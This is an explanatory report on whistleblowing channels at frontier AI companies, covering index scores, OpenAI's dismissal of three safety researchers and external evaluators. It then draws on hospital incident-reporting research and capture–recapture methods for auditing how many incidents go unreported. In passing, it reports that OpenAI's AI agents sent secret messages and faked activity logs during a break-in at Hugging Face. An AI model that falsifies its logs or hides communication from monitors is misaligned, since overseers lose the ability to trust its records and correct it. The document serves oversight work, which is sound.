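By June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were still the only two of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index to have published a whistleblowing policy. The institute scored all nine on 29 items, each from 0 to 10, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey:

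| Company | Score for whistleblowing policy |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 5.4 |
| Meta | 4.7 |
| xAI | 1.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud; Mistral | 0.5 each |
| DeepSeek; Z.ai | 0 each |

The large gap between Meta's and xAI's scores is meaningful, but the order of the top three companies is not. The institute gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way reporting, although OpenAI's policy lets the company communicate with anonymous reporters through the Integrity Line. It also gave OpenAI full marks for having a separate route for reports about senior executives, although AIWI could not find one in the policy.

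OpenAI's overall score is the average of its scores in five categories:

(8.4 + 7.4 + 5.6 + 0 + 5.5) / 5 ≈ 5.4

Full marks for two-way reporting would raise the first category to 9.6 and the total to 5.6. But OpenAI also received full marks for two deadlines that apply only to misconduct. For someone reporting a safety concern, those marks should be zero, which lowers the third category to 1.6 and the total to 4.8.

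The institute also gave 0 wherever it found no information, so a low score can reflect secrecy as well as poor protection. Z.ai skipped the survey's questions on whistleblowing. Alibaba's code of ethics tells employees to report to a compliance officer and forbids retaliation. Mistral says it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel. Neither Alibaba nor Mistral has published the details.

Much of Google DeepMind's score rests on the company's own description of rules that outsiders cannot read. Only Google's general code of conduct is public. It lists several ways to raise concerns, forbids retaliation, and covers contractors as well as employees.

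Meta told the institute that it was developing a procedure for reporting AI risks. Employees could report breaches of its safety framework or a catastrophic danger, anonymously if they wished. The reports would go to an internal governance group, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. A Chief AI Officer presumably wants to release competitive models, so someone who isn't responsible for releasing them should receive the reports too.

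The institute thinks Meta's conduct undermines its written policy. Transformer reports that Meta enforced an arbitration clause that barred Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, from promoting her book criticizing the company. Her complaints were not mainly about AI, but an AI researcher at Meta could reasonably take the case as a sign of how the company treats critics.

xAI told the institute in late 2025 that its policy explicitly covered only violations of law and set no deadlines. A researcher there who foresees a danger that breaks no law has little reason to think the channel is open to them.

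The next table compares the five companies that have disclosed the most. The scores for an impartial recipient come from the institute's index. Google DeepMind's deadlines and most of what is known about xAI come from the institute's late-2025 survey.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy | Yes | Only for the Responsible Scaling Policy | No; code of conduct only | No; harassment policy and code of conduct only | No |
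| Who is covered | Employees, interns, contractors and other service providers | Employees and board members; apparently research partners | Employees and contractors | Broad, by its own account | Employees |
| Who receives a safety concern | Compliance | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president | Several routes in the code of conduct | Planned: a governance group and two executives | Legal, human resources or a manager |
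| Deadlines for a safety concern | None | None found | By its own account, 7 days to acknowledge a report, 30 for an update and 90 for an outcome | Not public | None |
| Impartial recipient (out of 10) | 3 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Outside reporting | Any authority, without notice | Authorities; no protection for going to the press | Authorities and, by its own account, the press in some cases | Authorities; no protection for going to the press | Authorities |
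| Published results | None | No regular figures | None | None | None |

The row on impartial recipients is the hardest to judge from outside. In the late-2025 survey's question about independence, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all claimed that their whistleblowing staff could investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. The question was multiple choice and this was the most flattering option, so their answers are weak evidence.

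Employees also talk outside these channels. After Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google discussed the risks in encrypted chats and at private dinners, according to The Irish Times. Some formed a group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. Unlike most formal channels, a group chat offers an immediate reply from people who understand the problem. But nobody in the chat has to act on what they read. Using one may also be risky, because OpenAI's policy lists the unauthorised use of alternative communication channels as an example of misconduct.

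### Evaluators inside the building

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside checks that could give employees someone else to report concerns to. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would let evaluators such as METR verify that it kept its safety commitments and assess how well its models were aligned, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called giving evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea.

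On 29 September, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. One of its four commitments is to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, so a company that ignores it faces no legal penalty.

An evaluator who works inside an AI company could help an employee who has a concern. Nuclear plants have a resident inspector from the NRC, whom workers can approach without calling a hotline. An embedded evaluator would similarly be on hand, and would understand the work, see the company's systems firsthand and not report to the managers responsible for a release. But the NRC employs its inspectors, while an AI company would choose its evaluators and could decline to renew their contracts.

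OpenAI had already tried something similar on a small scale. After the break-in at Hugging Face, staff from METR and a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR worked in OpenAI's offices for six days. They made the findings about secret messages and faked logs during that visit, which shows how much outsiders can discover in a short time. The visit does not fulfil the September promises, because it took place before them and covered only one incident.

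OpenAI announced on 1 October that it had dismissed three safety researchers, two days after it signed the accord. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood during the investigation. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to Korbak, the company told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.

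In one of the other two cases, Mikita Balesni had been working on a commitment between companies to keep AI reasoning understandable to human monitors. According to Koch and his co-authors, he said he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". In the other, Jasmine Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and had reported it within minutes.

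OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said its investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the three researchers described in their open letter, but it did not give details. The public evidence does not show whether a technical contact shared more than OpenAI had agreed to or OpenAI used a confidentiality rule to get rid of a critic.

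After losing their jobs, the three researchers published their letter and sent it to OpenAI's board, its Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. The Compliance team can escalate safety concerns to two of these bodies. AIWI had noted in January that the policy gave employees no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee when they disagreed with an outcome.

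The dismissals, whatever the reason for them, leave other employees unsure what they may tell an evaluator. OpenAI could reduce that uncertainty by listing the kinds of information staff may share without approval and promising not to discipline anyone for sharing them. An evaluator's contract could also let any employee request a private conversation with the evaluator, and let the evaluator publish its conclusions even if the company objects. Without such terms, an evaluator may see only what the company's chosen contacts are willing to show.

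On 9 October OpenAI said it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details in the coming weeks. By then, the six-day visit in the summer was the closest it had publicly come to having evaluators inside the company.

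## How can one tell whether a reporting system works?

Frontier AI companies publish no regular figures on the safety concerns their employees raise. If one of them announced that it had received 50 reports this year, up from 25 last year, outsiders could not tell whether the company had become more dangerous or its employees more willing to speak up.

The number of reports depends on both:

R = N × r

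Here R is the number of reports, N is the number of incidents, and r is the chance that someone reports a given incident. If the company had 250 incidents last year and staff reported 10% of them, it received 25 reports. It would receive 50 this year if incidents doubled and staff still reported 10% of them. It would also receive 50 if incidents fell to 100 and staff reported half of them. Someone who knows only R can't tell which of these happened.

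### Well-led wards with more errors

*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) found that, across eight hospital units, detected drug error rates were higher where staff rated their nurse manager and their unit more highly. Edmondson had expected well-led teams to make fewer errors. She concluded that the detected rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them, and that willingness may matter more where errors have serious consequences.

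According to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*, a second researcher, whom Edmondson had not told about her results or hypothesis, also studied the units. In the two units with the most reported errors, nurses said it was normal to document mistakes and they were never afraid to tell the nurse manager. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes a nurse from a more punitive unit who was "made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad" after an error.

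Eight units are too few to show how much of the difference in reported errors came from candour. The better-led units may also have had sicker patients or given more drugs, which would produce more real errors. But a hospital that rewards units for low error counts risks rewarding those where nurses hide their mistakes.

### Counting harm without relying on reports

To measure r, someone has to find incidents without relying on staff reports and check how many of them staff had reported. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) did this for *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), using a random sample of 780 Medicare patients discharged from hospital in October 2008. Nurses and medical coders screened the patients' records for signs of possible harm, and physicians reviewed the cases they flagged. They identified 302 events in which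 medical care had harmed a patient, though not always through error.

The investigators then asked the hospitals which of these events their staff had reported. The hospitals answered for 293 events, of which staff had reported 40, or about 14%. Staff had reported only 2 of the 18 events that led to death or permanent disability.

Hospital administrators attributed most of the unreported events to confusion about what to report. They thought staff had probably not recognised 62% of all the events as reportable, often because nobody had made an obvious error, and that another 25% were of a kind staff usually reported but had missed this time. Fear could explain more of the underreporting than these answers suggest, because administrators may not know that their nurses are afraid, or may prefer not to say so.

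Staff reported every patient fall in the sample, but only 1 of 17 events involving catheters, such as infections. Hospitals train staff to report falls, and a fall happens at a definite moment. A hospital that ranked its dangers by number of reports would worry about falls and overlook catheters.

The investigators asked about events that were two years old, and some hospitals may have failed to find a report or been reluctant to hand it over. The true reporting rate could therefore be somewhat above 14%.

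When the investigators repeated the exercise for October 2018, they found that hospitals had missed 49% of events, down from 86%, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025). They could not tell whether hospitals had recorded another 16%. Staff reports may explain little of the improvement, because the newer figure also treats events that hospitals detected through other surveillance as caught. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals learned of most of the events they knew about from reviews of medical records or real-time patient monitoring.

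| | Patients discharged in October 2008 | Patients discharged in October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful events hospitals answered about | 293 | 266 |
| Events the hospital had recorded | 40 | 94 |
| Recorded events it investigated | 28 of 40 | 17 of the 48 with enough information |
| Investigated events that led to changes | 5 | 11 |

In the first study, fewer than 2% of the harmful events led a hospital to change a policy. The losses at each stage compound, as Drupsteen's formula for learning potential would predict. Not every event calls for a new policy, but hospitals could not judge whether the 253 unreported events did.

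Gaps in internal reporting also weaken legal duties to notify the authorities. In the first study, state rules required hospitals to report 35 of the events, but hospitals reported only 3. HHS OIG found that the hospitals' own reporting systems had missed most of the rest. A law like SB 53 has the same limitation, because a company can report only what it knows about.

Institutions that know about an event may still fail to report it. Hospitals in the later study had recorded 94 events. Medicare or state rules required them to report 15 of these, and they reported 5. An audit listed in HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* found that nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls that caused a major injury and a hospital stay, although such falls are hard to miss.

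### Do companies with more reports get into less trouble?

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American public companies. The data came from NAVEX, which also runs Anthropic's anonymous reporting platform. The companies with the most reports faced fewer fines and lawsuits, and the amounts were smaller, which suggests that a high number of reports is not mainly a sign of many problems.

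*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the researchers' summary of an earlier draft, gives the size of the difference in lawsuits. It compares companies whose use of their reporting systems differed by one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average company and one in the top sixth.

| Period after the reports | Pending lawsuits | Total settlements |
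|---|---|---|
| One year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
| Three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

The draft also found no sign that companies with busy internal channels had more employees going to regulators.

These results are evidence against treating a high number of reports as bad news, but they don't prove that reports prevent lawsuits. Companies that used their systems heavily also tended to be more profitable, and among larger companies, those with weak governance used them less. A careful board might encourage reports and also avoid lawsuits for other reasons. Stubben and Welch adjusted for the differences they could measure, but they couldn't measure everything that makes a company well run.

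Lawsuits are also a poor measure of danger. A company that hears about a grievance early may settle it quietly, which saves money without removing a hazard. About 55% of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment or discrimination, and only 8% concerned workplace safety. The researchers could not read what employees had written, so they could not check whether serious warnings had received an adequate response.

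A company can also have a hotline that achieves little. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire*, a 2023 laboratory study, warns that such systems can make a company look compliant even when misconduct is common. It also notes that evidence from real workplaces is rare.

### Millions of reports in England

England's National Health Service (NHS) launched a national system for patient-safety reports in 2003, modelled partly on aviation. It came to receive far more reports than ASRS, the American system for pilots. In *The problem with incident reporting*, Macrae (2015) argues that healthcare collects too many reports and does too little with them, because it copied aviation's collection of reports but not the investigations that make them useful.

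Airlines had investigated accidents for decades before they began to collect incident reports, so each report could start an inquiry. The NHS had no comparable experience. Macrae recalls that British Airways had 47 filing cabinets of old investigations in 1989, too many for anyone to search for trends, and thinks healthcare has built up a similar store of records that is too large to search.

Falls made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million NHS reports that Macrae cites. Another report of an ordinary fall rarely teaches anyone much, and hospitals could count falls in other ways. If staff keep reporting the same kind of incident, they are willing to speak up but the organisation is not learning. If the reports stop, the hospital may have solved the problem, or staff may have grown tired of reporting it.

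Macrae would have staff report mainly serious, unusual or surprising incidents, and would revise these criteria as understanding improves. He would also keep a category for incidents the criteria miss. He objects to judging hospitals by their report counts, because managers under pressure may manipulate the counts.

His article is a safety consultant's argument and does not compare hospitals with different systems. He also gives less weight to the use of a large national collection for finding faults that a single hospital would miss. A faulty pump may fail once in each of ten hospitals, and only someone who sees all ten reports will suspect the design. *Learning from incidents in healthcare* (2016) favours focusing on learning within each hospital, because the volume of reports overwhelms both local and national systems. That would reduce the burden on the national system, but someone would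 still have to compare reports across hospitals to find the faulty pump.

England has since changed much of what Macrae criticised. A national body for investigating patient-safety incidents began work in 2017 and became legally independent in 2023. In 2022 the NHS introduced a framework that lets hospitals choose most investigations based on what they expect to learn, instead of investigating every incident above a fixed level of seriousness. A new national reporting service replaced the old one in 2024.

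These reforms put more effort into investigation, but that doesn't yet show that patients are safer. Sehgal's review of such systems describes their impact as mixed, but it cites Macrae among the doubters, so it is not fully independent support for Macrae's view.

### What guardians have changed

The NHS also has Freedom to Speak Up Guardians, who help staff raise concerns. After a scandal over poor care at Stafford Hospital, a review led by the lawyer Robert Francis recommended in 2015 that every NHS trust appoint someone to this role. A nurse who doesn't trust her manager can go to the guardian, who takes the concern to someone able to deal with it and follows up. Guardians do not normally investigate concerns themselves.

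Guardians recorded about 7,000 cases in 2017–18 and about 32,000 in 2023–24. The number rose partly because more organisations appointed guardians. In the later year, only about a fifth of cases involved patient safety or the quality of care, and many of the others concerned colleagues' behaviour.

In each annual NHS staff survey from 2021 to 2024, about half of respondents said they were confident that their organisation would address a concern they raised. Freedom to Speak Up guardians may therefore have made it easier to speak without persuading more staff that anyone would act, though confidence might have fallen without them. Every trust had to appoint a guardian, so researchers have no similar trusts without guardians for comparison.

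A team led by Aled Jones studied guardians in English hospitals and reported in 2022 that some had far less time for the role than others, and some had none set aside. A guardian who fits the role around a full-time job will struggle to follow up with a manager who hasn't answered.

In 2025 the government announced that it would close the national office that supports guardians, though trusts would keep their guardians. The office also collected and published the case figures, so outsiders will continue to see them only if another body takes over that work.

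### Keeping reports coming

Employees who see nothing happen after a report are less likely to make another. Suppose an engineer at an AI company reports that the monitoring software loses some records of what AI agents do overnight. The recipient then has five things to do:

1. **Acknowledge the report.** A person, and not only an automatic message, confirms within a day or two that they have read it and asks about anything unclear.
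2. **Triage it.** The recipient ranks it by how much harm could follow, how soon, and whether the problem is new. Lost records should come before a confusing manual, even if 40 people have complained about the manual.
3. **Assign an owner.** One named person who controls the monitoring software takes responsibility for the problem and a date for dealing with it.
4. **Answer the reporter.** The engineer learns what the owner decided and why, including when the decision is to do nothing.
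5. **Verify the fix.** Someone other than the owner runs harmless test activity overnight, checks that the records appear, and repeats the test some weeks later.

Macrae thinks that sending feedback is still too passive, and he wants the people who report problems to help investigate them. Staff who only log problems and wait may stop fixing things themselves, and those who fix a problem without reporting it leave other teams exposed to it. In the example, the engineer probably knows better than the owner which records disappear, so she should help design the test.

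He also recommends that an independent safety team run the system and report directly to the board, as is typical at airlines. Line managers can still hear about incidents and help investigate them, but they can't filter out bad news before it reaches the board. They then have to explain what they have improved, and demanding this is less likely to frighten people than demanding to know who caused the failure.

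Recipients also need enough staff. If 50 reports arrive each month and the team resolves 40, it will have 120 unresolved after a year. A new report would then wait about three months if the team handled reports in order. Triage lets the team handle urgent reports sooner, but only more staff or fewer trivial reports will stop the queue from growing.

Closing a case is easier than fixing the problem, so a good public record shows whether each closed case was fixed. HHS OIG's later study, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, recommended that Medicare make its hospital inspectors prioritize the rule on tracking harm. HHS OIG listed that recommendation as "Closed Unimplemented" in November 2025. A company that published only the share of cases it had closed would count such a case as a success.

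### Estimating the incidents nobody saw

An outsider can sometimes estimate how many incidents a company has missed altogether. The method, capture–recapture, comes from biologists, who catch and mark some fish, release them, and count the marked ones in a second catch.

Suppose staff reported 40 incidents last year. Reviewers searching the company's computer logs found 60, and 12 of those were among the 40 that staff had reported. Staff had therefore reported 12 of the 60 incidents in the logs, or 20%. If they reported the same share of all incidents, then 40 is 20% of the total:

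total = 40 × 60 / 12 = 200

Twelve incidents appear in both lists, so the two lists together contain 40 + 60 − 12 = 88 different incidents. The other 200 − 88 = 112 are in neither list.

The estimate is rough even when the method suits the data. With only 12 matches, a standard approximation gives a range of about 120 to 265 for the true total, allowing only for chance. The method also assumes that both sources cover the same period and use the same definition of an incident, and that reviewers match the records correctly. If they missed three of the 12 matches, the estimate would rise to 267.

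The hardest assumption to meet is that the sources are independent, meaning that an incident in the logs is no more or less likely than any other to appear in a staff report. But obvious incidents tend to appear in both sources. The next table keeps the true total at 200 but divides the incidents into obvious and subtle ones.

| Kind of incident | True number | Reported by staff | Found in logs | Found in both |
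|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 50 | 25 | 40 | 20 |
| Subtle | 150 | 15 | 20 | 2 |
| All | 200 | 40 | 60 | 22 |

Staff still report 40 incidents and the logs still contain 60, but 22 now appear in both. The formula gives an estimated total of 40 × 60 / 22, or about 109. That implies 31 incidents escaped both sources, but the true number is 122. An auditor who can tell obvious incidents from subtle ones can estimate each kind separately. This gives 25 × 40 / 20 = 50 obvious incidents and 15 × 20 / 2 = 150 subtle ones, for the correct total of 200.

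The overlap can also be too small. If staff don't bother to report incidents they know the logs have caught, the two lists might share only 6 incidents, and the formula would give an estimate of 400. If staff learn about incidents from alerts that the logs trigger, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

Some incidents may be missing from both sources. If agents fake their activity logs, as OpenAI's did during the break-in at Hugging Face, and employees also rely on those logs, what the agents hid will appear in neither source, and the formula cannot count it. A third source helps, such as complaints from outside organisations whose systems an agent has entered.

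Other industries already have this kind of overlap. In a study of wildlife collisions that Wei and Heim cite, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the FAA's database and added details to another 7% that came from other sources. They also cite a study of an emergency department where clinicians' reports revealed the most new incidents, but patients, families and risk managers found some that clinicians had not reported.

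### Measures an outsider could audit

An auditor with access to a company's files could check six things without relying on the number of reports.

| Measure | How to check it | What could mislead the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Share of incidents that someone reported | Search a random sample of logs for incidents, then look for matching reports | Reviewers may miss subtle incidents |
| Time to acknowledge and decide | Read the dates on every report, including those still open | Staff may close difficult cases early |
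| Serious reports with a named owner and a reasoned answer | Read a random sample of case files | A standard reply can pass for an answer |
| Fixes that still work three months later | Repeat the test that revealed the problem | The company may offer only its best fixes for testing |
| What happened to the people who reported | Survey them confidentially, and compare their pay, promotions and departures with those of similar colleagues | People who have left may not respond |
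| Handling of a test report | With the board's consent, file a realistic concern and follow it | Staff may recognise the test |

The health inspectors used the first measure, which is better than capture–recapture when reviewers can find nearly every incident in the sample. The second measure should include open reports, because otherwise a team that answers easy reports in two days and ignores hard ones can truthfully publish an average of two days. For the fourth measure, the auditor should choose which fixes to test.

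The number of reports is still useful for prompting questions. If a team that usually reports five problems a month suddenly reports none, someone should ask why. But if a company ties bonuses to the count, employees will file trivial reports to raise it or withhold reports to lower it, depending on which is rewarded.

AI companies are small enough that percentages based on their incidents are unreliable. If an auditor finds ten incidents, of which staff had reported three, the true reporting rate could be from about 7% to 65%. The auditor could combine several years of data, or read every serious case instead of a sample. Publishing details of three cases could identify the people who reported them, so the auditor may have to publish a judgement on how the company handled the cases and keep the files confidential.
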